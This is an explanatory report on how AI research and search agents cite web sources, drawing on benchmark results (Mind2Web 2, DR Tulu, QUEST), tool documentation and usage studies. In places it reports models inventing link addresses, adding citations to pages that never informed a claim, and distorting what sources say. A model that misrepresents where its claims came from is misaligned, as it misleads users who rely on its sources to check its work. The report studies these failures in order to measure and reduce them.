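The DR Tulu researchers also trained two copies of the same model from step 650 to step 1,300, one with the citation reward and one without it. On four benchmarks for long reports, the average scores were 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. On the scientific questions, where citation precision and recall are part of the score, the results were 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without it. The researchers concluded that most of DR Tulu's overall improvement came from the changing criteria.

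Both copies had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so this comparison tested only whether the agent needed it for another 650. It does not show that the reward was useless, and the overall scores could hide small changes in citation. The later decline suggests that an agent can keep citing for a while without a specific reward for it and then slowly lose the habit, which would fit the earlier argument that a habit can drift when the reward does not depend on it. But the researchers had no second copy with the reward left on throughout, so something else in the long training run may have caused the decline.

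Developers also have a practical reason to leave out citation rewards, because checking citations can be slow. DR Tulu's final training run took 70 days, and its citation checks were slow even though the passages were already stored. QUEST also has to retrieve the linked pages. A developer who mainly wants correct answers could reasonably decide that the extra checks aren't worth the time.

### Later scores on Mind2Web 2

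Xie and colleagues tested several research agents on *Mind2Web 2*, where a missing source can cost as much as a wrong answer. They report success rates on 120 tasks, the number that OSU NLP Group's *Mind2Web 2 Overview* gives for the private test set behind its leaderboard. The table also includes BrowseComp, which grades only the final answer:

| Agent | Base model | BrowseComp | Mind2Web 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
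| DR Tulu | Qwen3-8B | not tested | 1.6% |
| OpenResearcher | Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 26.3% | 14.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.4% | 16.7% |
| OpenAI's deep research | not public | 51.5% | 28.0% |
| QUEST-30B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.0% | 28.6% |
| QUEST-35B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 45.5% | 30.7% |

Tongyi DeepResearch and QUEST-30B make the most informative pair because they started from the same base model. Tongyi scored 6.4 points higher on BrowseComp, which doesn't require sources. QUEST-30B scored 11.9 points higher, or about 14 tasks, on *Mind2Web 2*, which does require them, even though its demonstrations came from Tongyi. We would expect this pattern if training with citations had made the difference.

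Other differences between the two agents could explain it. Tongyi trained on artificial questions with a single answer, much like those in BrowseComp. QUEST trained on tasks with many requirements and on open-ended reports, and its grading trees follow the design of *Mind2Web 2*. Its demonstrations had links added, and some came from second attempts in which the teacher had seen hints about its mistakes. QUEST also summarises its earlier findings, which could help with long tasks whether or not the answer needs links. The researchers compared versions of QUEST-35B after each stage of training, but a whole stage changes much more than the citation reward.

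The *Mind2Web 2* score combines correctness with attribution, so it can't separate these causes. QUEST-30B may have found more of the required items, linked sources for more of them, or both. Tongyi must have given sources in some of its answers, since a full success normally requires them. To isolate the reward's effect, researchers would need to train a second copy of QUEST on the same data, but without s_fact or the source checks in s_rubric.

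The comparison with OpenAI is even weaker. The 28% score matches the one from spring 2025, so it probably comes from the original version of the benchmark, before its authors updated some tasks. QUEST-30B's lead of 0.6 points amounts to less than one task.

DR Tulu was trained with an explicit citation reward and still completed only about two of the 120 tasks (1.6%). On the scientific questions, its citations had been better than those of OpenAI's deep research. Xie and colleagues conclude that it is good at writing reports but not at tasks with objective requirements. Rewarding citations in reports is therefore not enough to teach an agent to find specific items and cite a source for each one.

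DR Tulu's low score could have several causes. It is a much smaller model than the others, and its reinforcement learning used only questions that call for long answers. It also cites passage identifiers, which may have hurt its score because the judge in *Mind2Web 2* looks for web addresses and can't use an identifier unless software converts it into a link. DR Tulu may also have stopped searching too early. It averaged 4.3 tool calls on the scientific questions, while the people who attempted *Mind2Web 2* opened an average of 110 pages per task.

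## How a visited page becomes a link in the answer

To cite a page, an agent must receive the page's address, keep it until the end of the task and put it beside the right claim. Web search tools make this fairly easy because they return the address and the text together. Tools for controlling a browser often return only a picture of the page, so the model may have to retype the address much later or answer without it. Developers can prevent invented links by letting the model cite only pages in a log of its visits. The cited page may still not support the claim, and some pages load without an error but lack the content a user would expect.

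### Search tools

Each result from Anthropic's web search tool contains the page's address, title and time of last update, along with an encrypted copy of its content. To continue the conversation, the developer must send that copy back unchanged, or the request fails. The text and its address therefore stay together from one turn to the next.

When the model cites a result, the tool attaches the address, the title and a short excerpt to that part of the answer. Anthropic doesn't count these fields towards the tokens a developer pays for, which suggests that software copies the address from the search result and the model doesn't generate it. The excerpt may not cover the whole claim. In Anthropic's example, the answer says that the mathematician Claude Shannon was born in Petoskey, Michigan, and gives his birth date. The excerpt includes the date but ends before any mention of the town,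 so a reader would have to open the page to check the birthplace.

OpenAI's *Web search* and Google's guide to its search tool both describe citations that contain an address, a title and two numbers marking where the cited passage begins and ends in the answer. Google also has a format that lists each source once and connects passages to entries in that list.

A source can still disappear after the model has finished. In Google's example, the answer about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament contains no links, and its two sources are in a separate field. The guide's first sample program prints only the answer, so a developer who copied it would show users no sources. Adding a sentence at the start of the answer also makes all the position numbers point to the wrong words. Anthropic warns that a prompt asking for only JSON, a data format for programs, may produce few or no citations.

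### Browser tools

With computer-use tools, the developer's software reports the results of the model's actions. Anthropic requires an image when the model asks for a screenshot or a closer view, but accepts a short text such as "OK" for most other actions. OpenAI's computer tool expects a screenshot after each group of actions. In one of OpenAI's sample programs, the screenshot shows only the page, without the browser's address bar.

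Google's sample code takes the same kind of screenshot but also sends the current address as text, and Google's *Computer Use model and tool* lists this as a normal step in the loop. Developers who use the other two companies' tools could probably do something similar, such as returning the address instead of "OK".

OpenAI and Anthropic also offer tools specifically for web pages. OpenAI's tool returns the page's text in one result and the addresses of the open tabs in another. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* describes a tool that gives the agent the page's structure alongside the screenshot. In an example from Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the model opens a page with a command that contains the page's address, so the address stays in the record. If the model clicked a link instead, the command would not contain the address.

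As of late 2026, the tools compare as follows:

| Tool | What it returns | Where the page's address appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic web search | Search results and a cited answer | In each result and citation |
| OpenAI web search | A cited answer and, on request, a list of all pages consulted | In each citation and in the list |
| Google Search tool | An answer with citations in a separate field | In each citation |
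| Anthropic computer use | An image, or a short text such as "OK" | In the image, if it shows the address bar |
| OpenAI computer tool | A screenshot | In the image, if it shows the address bar |
| Google computer use | A screenshot and a short text | In the text |
| OpenAI browser tools | Page text and a list of controls | In a separate list of open tabs |
| Anthropic browser tool | A screenshot and the page's structure | In the model's command, if it opened the page by address |

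For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends another approach, in which the model writes code to control the browser or desktop. One extra line of code would print the browser's current address, but only if the model includes it.

Even a tool that always reports the current page's address may not report the most useful one. If an agent reads the prices of three desks on a search results page, it receives the address of that page, not the addresses of the desks' own pages.

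### Losing the address on a long task

Suppose an agent reads a desk's price on its fifth step and writes the answer on its sixtieth. Everything it reads in between has to fit into the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. OpenAI limits this window to 128,000 tokens for web search, even for models that can handle more. When the record of the agent's steps grows too long, the software has to drop or summarise the early ones, or end the task. A summary such as "Lind desk, white, $179, in stock" is enough to continue shopping but leaves out the page's address.

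If the model then has to supply a link, it may reconstruct the address from its memory of the site's naming pattern. This could explain why some of Operator's links were wrong by only a few words.

Rare copying errors can break many links when addresses are long, even if the address is still in the model's context. If we assume a hypothetical accuracy of 99.9% per character, a model would copy an 80-character address correctly about 92% of the time (0.999^80). In an answer with three such links, all three would be right only 79% of the time.

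Dead links are some evidence that models wrote the addresses themselves. Rao and colleagues found that 10.1% of the links they tested from OpenAI's deep research system were dead, but about two-thirds of these had a copy in the Wayback Machine, so those pages had once existed. We would expect this from a system that finds real pages through a slightly outdated index.

Four of OpenAI's quicker search models had fewer dead links, between 5.4% and 8.8%, but none of their dead links, about 110 in total, had an archived copy. That is unlikely to be chance. The archive misses some real pages, but this suggests that the models invented most of these addresses. The researchers took the links from the text of the answers, where a model can write an address even if its search tool also provides structured citations.

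### Asking for links and writing them down

The simplest fix is to tell the model in the prompt to include links in its answer. This can work if the model has the address and would otherwise leave it out. It can't recover an address the model never received, and it may encourage the model to guess one. Telling the model to write down a page's address as soon as it finds a fact there should help more.

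QUEST's software does something similar by keeping a table of facts and addresses. When the agent's record passes a set length, GPT-5-mini condenses the whole record, including the pages and the agent's reasoning, into three groups of entries. Xie and colleagues describe them as follows:

- **Trusted** entries are facts that the agent has already checked against their source pages.
- **Untrusted** entries are claims that other sources contradict, with the reason for doubting them.
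- **Uncertain** entries are claims with only partial support, with a page to visit or a search to repeat.

The agent continues with this table instead of the full record. For the desks, a trusted entry might hold the $179 price and the address of the product page. An uncertain entry might hold a reviewer's claim about the desk's weight limit and the address of the manual.

The table preserves a source only if GPT-5-mini copies both the fact and the address correctly. The agent can reuse trusted entries without checking them again, so a copying error may end up in the answer. GPT-5-mini also uses the agent's reasoning to decide what the agent has checked, and that reasoning could describe a check that never happened.

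### Citing a page by its ID

A more reliable method is to keep the address out of the model's hands. The software logs every page the agent opens and gives each one a short ID, and the model cites the ID. Suppose the log contains two versions of the same desk:

| ID | End of the address | Page title |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P5 | lind-white-100x50-40871926 | Lind desk, white, small |
| P7 | lind-white-120x60-40871936 | Lind desk, white, large |

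The large desk costs $179. Its price becomes a linked claim in five steps:

1. When the page loads, the software reads the address from the browser and saves it as P7.
2. It sends the ID to the model together with the page's text or screenshot.
3. Any later summary keeps the ID beside the fact, as in "large Lind desk, $179, P7". This takes up much less room than the address.
4. The model writes "P7" after the price in its answer.
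5. The software looks up P7 and replaces it with the saved address. If the log has no such ID, it removes the citation or asks the model to try again.

The model could still go wrong in several ways:

| What the model writes about the large desk | What the user gets | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $179 and a retyped address with one wrong digit | A dead link or the wrong product | Invalid attribution or unsupported claim |
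| $179, P7 | The right page | Supported claim |
| $179, P70 | No link, because P70 is not in the log | Missing attribution |
| $179, P5 | A working link to the small desk | Unsupported claim |
| $159, P7 | A working link to a page that shows $179 | Unsupported claim |
| $179 | No link | Missing attribution |

The answer can't contain an invented link as long as the software removes any address the model types itself. But the log records only which pages the agent opened, not whether a page supports the sentence beside it. Short IDs also add a small risk, because a mistake in "P7" may produce the ID of another real page, which the user has to read to discover the problem. Typing mistakes in a long address usually produce a dead link, which the user notices on clicking it. Longer IDs with random letters would make a mistake less likely to match another page.

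The software could also search the saved page for the price in the answer before inserting the link. This would catch the wrong price in the fifth row, because "159" isn't on the page, but it could miss a wrong price that appears elsewhere on the page. It also wouldn't work for claims the model has paraphrased.

Developers can build this kind of log with existing tools. Anthropic's *Search results* guide describes a feature that lets them supply their own documents, and each citation includes the source and title they provided. In a 2025 version of the guide, the source could be either a web address or an identifier. A developer could save the text of each visited page and return it to the model in this form. DR Tulu already cites passages by identifier.

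There is little direct evidence on how much a log helps. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's deep research system may have had relatively few invented links (3.5%) because it could link only to pages it had visited. They couldn't check this because they had no access to the system. If the restriction was strict, the 3.5% must be real pages that went offline without reaching the archive.

### Checking or adding links afterwards

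Another approach is to test the links after the answer is written. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tries each link and looks for an archived copy if the page is missing. The models answered 435 questions and could correct their links. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a separate breakdown in the same paper, the researchers class 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, so 0.6% may be too low.

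The model also has to act on the tool's results. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links it had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the three main models' links, often because websites blocked automated visitors or required payment.

When a model replaces a dead link, it looks for a page that fits a claim it has already written. The new page may support the claim, but the citation is *faithful* only if the model based the claim on that page. For example, if a model writes that a desk costs $179 because it learned the price in training, a link it later adds to a shop page with the same price is not a faithful citation.

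Unfaithful citations may not bother a user who only wants to confirm a price. They matter more when sources disagree, because a model that starts with a claim and then looks for a page to match it may pass over newer pages that list a different price. They also mislead anyone trying to trace an error, since the cited page played no part in it.

QUEST's demonstrations may contain unfaithful citations, since GPT-5-mini inserted the links after the answers were finished. Citing while writing makes unfaithful ones less likely but doesn't rule them out. The model generates a page ID the same way it generates any other text, so it can write "$179" from memory and then add "P7" because that page seems to fit.

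There is only indirect evidence of how often agents cite pages that did not inform their answers. The agents in *LiveBrowseComp* seemed to search mainly to confirm answers they already had, and agents that search this way would often cite such pages. GopherCite wrote each claim before choosing a quotation, so it could have done the same. Neither study measured how often this happened.

A researcher could measure this by changing the price on a saved copy of the page from $179 to $189 and running the agent again. If the agent still answers $179 and cites the same link, it almost certainly did not get the price from that page. The test would need pages that are the agent's only source for a fact, because an agent that sees a different price elsewhere may have good reason to prefer it.

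### Pages that load without their content

A page can be in the visit log even though the agent never saw its content. Web servers return a status code for each request, and 200 means success. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, measured how often pages returned with this code lack their main content.

In October 2026, Zhang requested 7,293 pages with a simple program that downloads a page without running its scripts, and again with a full browser. The pages came from popular and less popular websites, from lists that some sites publish for AI systems, and from the sources cited in ExpertQA, a collection of questions from experts. The simple program received the success code for 60.2% of the pages, and 20.9% of those lacked their main content. The next table counts all the responses with a success code, including 172 from addresses that Zhang made up as a test:

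| What arrived | Example | Responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main content | An article or product page | 3,575 |
| An empty frame | A product list that shows only "Loading" | 354 |
| An error message or a different page | The site's homepage | 341 |
| A test for automated visitors | An image puzzle | 159 |
| A refusal | A notice that the site is unavailable in the visitor's location | 83 |
| A placeholder | A domain with no website | 27 |
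| A consent notice | A privacy notice that replaces the article | 21 |

The language model that sorted these responses seems to have been somewhat too strict. When a different model reviewed a sample from one part of the data, the estimate for that part fell from 25.5% to 20.0% (95% confidence interval 13% to 28%). The problem was common, but its exact size is uncertain.

The simple program retrieved cited pages less successfully than average. It received the success code for 52.1% of the ExpertQA sources, but 23.2% of those lacked their main content, so it got the expected content from only about 40% of the cited pages. Another 25.7% of the sources openly refused the request.

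An agent that receives an empty frame may take the price from memory and cite the page anyway. The link works and the page is in the log, so neither a link checker nor a page ID would reveal the problem. Among the sites that answered Zhang's made-up addresses, 13.1% returned the success code, so a link checker that relies on this code would also accept invented links to those sites. Anthropic's web search also returns the success code, 200, when a search fails, with the error message inside the response.

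A correct citation can also look wrong when the program checking it fails to load the page's content. A browser agent may read a price on a page and cite it correctly, while a simpler checking program retrieves the page without the price. The simpler program missed the main content of 11.4% of the pages where the full browser showed it, and the browser missed the content of 6.5% of the pages that the simpler program could read. The browser was also about 12 times slower, so using it to check every citation would take much more time.

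Zhang used 6,156 pairs of claims and sources from ExpertQA to estimate how much missing page content affects citation checks. A checker that assumed every page with a success code had its content would classify 21.9% of the sources as having changed and no longer supporting their claims. After Zhang accounted for missing content, the figure was 5.8%. A citation reward based on the uncorrected checker could penalise an agent for many good links.

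Simple tests can catch most of these failures by checking for very short text, a redirect to the homepage, or a close resemblance to the site's response to a made-up address. Together, these tests caught 86% of the unusable responses in the reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 5% of the good ones. Zhang recommends that agents explicitly report the outcome of each page request. If a visit log stored that outcome beside each page ID, the software could block citations to pages whose content never arrived.

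## How often products in use show their sources

AI search systems cite sources inconsistently. In a study of about 14,000 answers from spring 2025, 30% had no citation that the researchers could match to a search, although that figure is probably too high. In ordinary conversations with four AI assistants, only about 6% of answers involved a web search. Those answers typically had a few links, but the number varied widely between products. The studies did not test browser agents, so they don't show whether agents cite sources less reliably than search systems.

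### Pages read and pages credited

In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI search systems use web pages without crediting them. They analysed 13,929 answers from 11 models by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The answers came from Search Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

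The researchers define the *attribution gap* as the number of distinct pages in a model's search log minus the number of distinct pages it cites. A citation counts only if it is in the text of the answer and the page is also in the log. They assume the provider has already removed irrelevant pages from the log, so they treat every remaining page as one the model used.

| | OpenAI (GPT-4o) | Google (Gemini) | Perplexity (Sonar) |
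| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Answers with no pages in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Median pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median attribution gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Sonar almost always searched, but it typically cited only half of the ten pages in its log. The paper's abstract gives a lower figure of three to four pages.

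Because gaps also depend on the topic and on the length of the answer, the researchers fitted a statistical model with two parts:

expected gap = P(gap > 0) × average gap when there is one

For a typical answer about current affairs with five pages in the log, the model predicts 3.0 uncited pages for Gemini, 3.1 for Sonar and 0.2 for OpenAI. Gemini leaves at least one page uncited in 70% of such answers, with an average of about 4.3 uncited pages in those answers, while Sonar does so in 99%, with an average of about 3.1.

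Strauss and colleagues also write that gaps are 76% larger for shopping questions than for other topics. That figure seems to be the increase in the odds of having any gap, compared with questions about programming. Their detailed results show much smaller differences in the size of the gap for two of the three companies. Gemini's predicted gap is 3.5 pages for shopping and 2.1 to 3.4 for other topics, and Sonar's is 3.7 and 3.1 to 3.9.

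### A gap is not a missing source

Strauss and colleagues were mainly concerned about publishers, who may stop producing good material if AI systems use it without credit. A user who wants to check the price of a desk has a different interest, and the attribution gap is a poor guide to it. Suppose four systems each report the prices of three desks:

| What the system does | Pages in the log | Pages cited | Attribution gap | Prices with no source |
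| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks ten shops and links each price | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 of 3 |
| Reads four pages and gives no links | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Reads one page and links only the first price | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| Answers from memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 3 |

The system with the largest gap is the only one that gives a source for every price. A system that never searches has a gap of zero, so the researchers report skipped searches separately.

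Skipping the search can be a reasonable choice, though they describe it as a form of exploitation. According to Google's documentation, the model first determines whether a search could improve the answer. Some visitors to Search Arena wanted a poem or a translation, which may need no sources. Answers had no citations 40% of the time for games and creative writing, and 44% of the time for education. The missing citations in education are harder to excuse if those answers were mostly factual.

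### Did Gemini really give no sources?

The 92% figure for Gemini conflicts with a count from Arena, which runs the website. Arena reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's models cited the fewest sources, at 2 to 2.5 per answer, so Gemini's average must have been higher. If 92% of Gemini's answers had no citations, the other 8% would need an average of at least 25 citations for the overall average to reach 2.

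Strauss and colleagues rejected Arena's citation data because it did not clearly separate citations from search results. If Arena counted some pages that Gemini found but did not cite, its average citation count would be too high.

But the researchers' own count may have missed citations that users could see. Google's API returned sources separately from the answer, so a count based on the text alone would miss them unless the platform had inserted the links before saving the answer. The researchers also discarded numbered references that they couldn't match to a page in the log, mostly from Gemini's answers. Some of these may have been real citations with incomplete records.

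*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that visitors saw answers with clickable citations in the text and an expandable list of references. In a separate test, the same team put Gemini 2.5 Pro with search on a general chat site and turned off its inline citations so that they wouldn't influence the votes. This suggests that the platform could normally display citations for Gemini.

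So the true share of Gemini answers that users saw without a source is probably well below 92%. It is unlikely to be much below 34%, the share with no recorded search, unless the logs also left out searches.

More recently, the marketing agency Seer Interactive monitored 82,000 responses and reported that Gemini's citation rate fell from 99% in February 2026 to 76% in March. The agency may have counted citations differently, so its figures don't establish an improvement since 2025. If the drop is real, a measurement of how often a product cites sources can be out of date within a month.

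### OpenAI's short logs

OpenAI's models had almost no attribution gap, but Strauss and colleagues doubt that the models credited nearly everything they read. They suspect that OpenAI's logs listed little more than the pages the answers cited. About 7% of the pages these models cited were missing from the logs, so either the logs were incomplete or the models had supplied some addresses from memory. In a few informal tests, ChatGPT's website also showed far more visited pages than the logs did.

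The researchers also compared pairs of answers to the same question. For each model, they estimated the number of extra citations per extra page opened, both relative to the opposing model, after adjusting for topic, length and opponent. This measure, which they call citation efficiency, ranged from 0.19 to 0.45 and varied more between models from the same company than between companies. They conclude that design choices, rather than technical limits, determine how much a system cites.

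This measure is flawed because it partly reflects the opponent. Imagine a model that always opens four pages and never cites any. On one question its opponent opens five pages and cites two, and on another its opponent opens ten and cites four. The model trails by one page and two citations on the first question, and by six pages and four citations on the second. Its citation deficit grows by two when its page deficit grows by five, so its citation efficiency is 0.4 although it has never cited anything. This may be why Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.43, close to the top, in a study that found hardly any citations from Gemini. The conclusion about design may still be right, since the products clearly differ, but these coefficients are weak evidence for it.

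### What donated conversations show

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in normal use. They recruited 613 users, who requested copies of their own data under European privacy law and donated them. The 171,264 donated conversations include search results and citations where the company's export recorded them.

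Only 48,703 of about 845,000 answers involved a web search. In the rest, the model had looked nothing up and so had no page to cite. The share of answers with a search was highest for ChatGPT, at 6.1%, and lowest for Claude, at 2.6%, and it has been rising on all four platforms.

The researchers then sent the same 1,000 questions to one model from each company through its developer interface. ChatGPT had searched on half of these questions in the original conversations. GPT-5.3 searched on 140 questions, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. A user's chance of getting a source therefore depends heavily on whether the model searches at all.

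Both the developer's instructions and the model affect how often a model searches. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3, its searches fell from 634 to 478. When they gave GPT-5.3 the instructions for o4-mini, its searches rose from 140 to 169. The models stayed far apart even under the same instructions, so most of the difference probably comes from the models themselves, including their training. The experiment measured searches rather than citations, but it suggests that changing the prompt may not be enough to change a model's established behavior.

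For answers that did involve a search, the researchers calculated a *citation rate*, the share of search results that the answer cites:

| System | Search results per answer | Cited pages per answer | Citation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Users' conversations** | | | |
| ChatGPT | 28.4 | 4.0 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 16.6 | 3.5 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 40.7 | 0.7 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 14.4 | 4.9 | 34.1% |
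| **Laboratory tests** | | | |
| GPT-5.3 | 35.3 | 3.8 | 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7 | 8.2 | 39.7% |
| Grok-4.3 | 22.3 | 5.7 | 25.5% |

The researchers give no citation figures for DeepSeek's model in the laboratory tests.

Grok cited an average of 0.7 pages per answer, so at least 30% of its answers to users had no citation even though it had searched. The newer Grok model averaged 5.7 cited pages in the laboratory. The earlier models may have cited much less, or Grok's export may leave out some citations that users saw.

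The ChatGPT data also support the suspicion about OpenAI's logs. GPT-4o cited 17.5% of its search results in users' conversations, whereas it appeared to cite nearly all of them in the Search Arena logs. The two settings used different versions of OpenAI's search, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference is very large.

### Why a low citation rate can be harmless

Not every search result is worth citing. A search for white desks may return 30 pages, including duplicates, pages for black desks and shops that don't deliver to the user's country, and a good answer would cite few of them. If the search tool had returned 15 pages and the answer had cited the same ones, the citation rate would have doubled.

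The share of search results that ChatGPT cited fell from 17.5% for GPT-4o to 7.8% for GPT-5.2. This may be because newer models choose from more pages, not because they cite fewer. Amani and colleagues found that the number of cited pages per answer stayed fairly stable over time on each platform, while the number of search results changed a lot.

A model can also cite less because it selects more carefully. Miroyan and colleagues found that Perplexity's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cited fewer sources than similar models without this step. They suggest that the reasoning models discard irrelevant pages first.

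The number of links per answer is a little more informative. On questions where every model searched, Claude cited an average of 7.8 pages and GPT-5.3 cited 3.9, although GPT-5.3 had more results to choose from. These averages don't show whether the answers had enough links, because a longer answer may need more.

Amani and colleagues came closer to measuring missing attribution by splitting answers into single claims. A language model checked each claim against the cited pages, then checked the unsupported claims against search results the answer had not cited. Its judgements matched human annotators' 93% of the time. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by an uncited search result, depending on the system and the setting.

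These percentages only approximate the rate of missing attribution. Some of the claims may have linked to a page that didn't support them, which makes them unsupported rather than unsourced. The model may also have written a claim from memory even though a page in the results agreed with it.

At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page that the search returned. In ChatGPT's answers, these claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.33 for claims that an uncited result supported and 3.47 for claims that the citation beside them supported. A reader can't tell from a sentence with no link whether the model left out a good source or never had one.

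### Browser agents are missing from these counts

None of these studies tested an agent that clicks through websites. In *Before AI agents act for us*, Omena, Tucci and Kishwar name ChatGPT's agent mode, Opera's Neon and Perplexity's Comet as products that can act on the web, but their data concern GPT-4o's web search. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems, made up of language models with search, search tools for AI systems, and Google. Neither these comparisons nor the larger studies cover Claude in Chrome or Gemini in Chrome, which bring Anthropic's and Google's assistants into the browser.

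We can't fill this gap with results for the same companies' search products, because a model that cites many pages when it works from search results might cite far fewer when it works from screenshots. ChatGPT agent, now discontinued, would have been a useful test because it could work from either.

Anyone who measures browser agents will also have to decide what counts as showing a source. An agent could give the user any of three things:

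- A **link** beside a claim lets the user open the page, but the page may not show what the agent saw after it logged in or set a filter.
- A **screenshot** preserves what was on the screen, including a price that appeared only after several clicks. The user can't follow it to the rest of the page.
- An **activity log** lists the pages or actions in order. It may contain the right page, but the user has to work out which of 60 steps produced the price.

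The fairest approach would be to record each kind of display separately, such as links, screenshots and activity logs, and count how many claims a user could trace with it. Counting only links would miss a clear screenshot of the price. A list of 60 pages would count as a citation if any activity log were accepted.

According to Search Engine Roundtable, Google has tested moving the source cards in its AI Mode to the bottom of the page, and OpenAI has tested showing ChatGPT's sources in a box that opens on a click. These changes might make users less likely to notice the sources, even though answers would have as many as before. But companies have a reason to keep sources visible, because visitors to Search Arena tended to prefer answers with more citations.

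Strauss and colleagues propose that AI companies publish a standard record for each answer, with an identifier and a relevance score for every page the system retrieved. Outsiders could then compare the pages a model read with the pages it credited. For a browser agent, the record would also need to show which version of the page was open when the agent read each fact, because one address can display different prices as the user changes the options.

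To find out whether browsing leads to missing sources in products that combine it with searching, a researcher would have to count the claims from each method separately. Suppose an assistant finds three desks by searching and links each one, then opens the shops' checkout pages to get the delivery costs and reports those without sources. Half of its six claims lack links, but a count of links per answer would make it look like an ordinary search system.

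## How missing sources make answers hard to check

A user can check an answer with a source by reading one page. Without a source, the user has to find that page first, which can take almost as long as doing the task. Links are often wrong, few people open them, and people trust an answer more when it has them. But even a wrong link gives the user something to check, since the user can open it and see the mistake. An agent's log or screenshots can also serve as evidence, and they are usually better than a link for a completed action such as a booking.

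### Finding the page and reading it

To check a claim, a reader has to find a page that could settle it, then read enough of the page to see whether it does. A link removes most of the searching.

Finding the right pages can take a long time. People who attempted tasks from *Mind2Web 2* averaged 18 minutes and 110 pages per task, about ten seconds per page. They can't have read most of those pages closely, so they must have spent much of the time ruling pages out. A reader who has the right links can skip this work.

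If an answer has no links, the reader may have to repeat a little of the search or nearly all of it, depending on the claim. "The large Lind desk costs $179" is fairly easy to check because the reader can find the product page by name, while "A white desk costs $179" is much harder. The hardest claims to check are about everything the agent saw, such as "these are the three cheapest white desks", because the reader has to look at the other desks too, which amounts to doing the task again. Links to the three product pages would confirm the prices, but to confirm the ranking, the reader would also need a link to the shop's full list of white desks, sorted by price.

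A reader who follows a link to a long page still has to search it for the supporting text. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) compared citations of whole documents with citations of selected passages, which in one version were 45 times shorter on average. Annotators took roughly half as long to check the passage citations.

The wording of an answer also affects how long it takes to check. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, timed 31 annotators as they judged whether cited passages supported a sentence. Paraphrases took over 40% longer to check than direct quotations, and some freely written answers took up to three times as long. With a quotation, the reader only has to make sure it isn't out of context. However, the annotators found the freer answers more useful, so a product that only quoted its sources would be easy to check but less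 pleasant to use.

Citations can also be too short. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) found that models cited less accurately when they had to cite small pieces of text. Switching to the best length improved citation quality by 2% to 97%, with a median gain of 40%. In one example, splitting the text separated the name Alberic III from the relationship the answer described. A link to the whole page with a short excerpt beside it avoids this problem, because the reader can look at the surrounding text.

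### Memory, quality and the cause of an error

When an agent makes a claim without a link, the reader can't tell whether it came from a page the agent read a minute ago or from training that ended months earlier. This hardly matters for a historical figure's birthplace, but it matters a lot for a price, which may have changed since. A link lets the reader check whether the page still shows that price, though it doesn't prove that the agent used the page, since a model can find a matching link after writing the claim.

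Readers also need to know the source to judge its quality. Seo and colleagues found that 27.1% of citations pointed to an unsuitable kind of source for the subject. A personal blog, for example, might be fine for a cooking question but not for a medical one. Blogs and social media supplied 29.2% of all citations, compared with 17.5% for official institutions and 8.8% for research.

The models that chose suitable sources often did not report them faithfully. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were unsuitable, but 42.3% distorted the source. Claude Haiku distorted the source in only 12.3% of its citations, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable. Without links, readers of Claude Haiku's answers could not have known that many of the claims came from blogs.

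AI assistants also differ in how up to date their sources are. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) rated 1,517 references from nine assistants on this, using a scale from 1 to 4. The averages ranged from 1.76 for Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS to 3.39 for ChatGPT.

A source also helps to explain a mistake. In *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues asked six models with web search about BBC news stories during two weeks of February 2026. The most common cause of wrong answers (38.8%) was failure to find a useful article. In another 32.7% of wrong answers, the model found a relevant article whose details didn't answer the question. A user who sees only the wrong answer can't tell which of these happened.

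Suppose an agent reports that a desk costs $179, but the shop charges $219 at checkout. The agent may have opened the page for the small version, read an outdated copy, or misread the right page. With a link to the source, the user can usually work out which error occurred within a minute. The user can fix the first problem by naming the size, but the developer has to fix the other two.

### Programs that check or use the answer

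Programs that grade answers also depend on sources. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes one for research reports. It finds each citation, retrieves the page and uses a language model to judge whether the page supports the sentence that cites it. Three of the 14 models tested produced reports with valid citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions. The program could not grade the citations in their other reports, so these three models' accuracy scores are based on a minority of their reports.

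A grading program could instead look for evidence itself. This would take longer and cost more, and the program might find a different page from the one the agent used. If it found nothing, the claim could be false or the search could have been poor. The graders in *Mind2Web 2* avoid this problem by failing any claim that lacks a required source, whether or not the claim is true.

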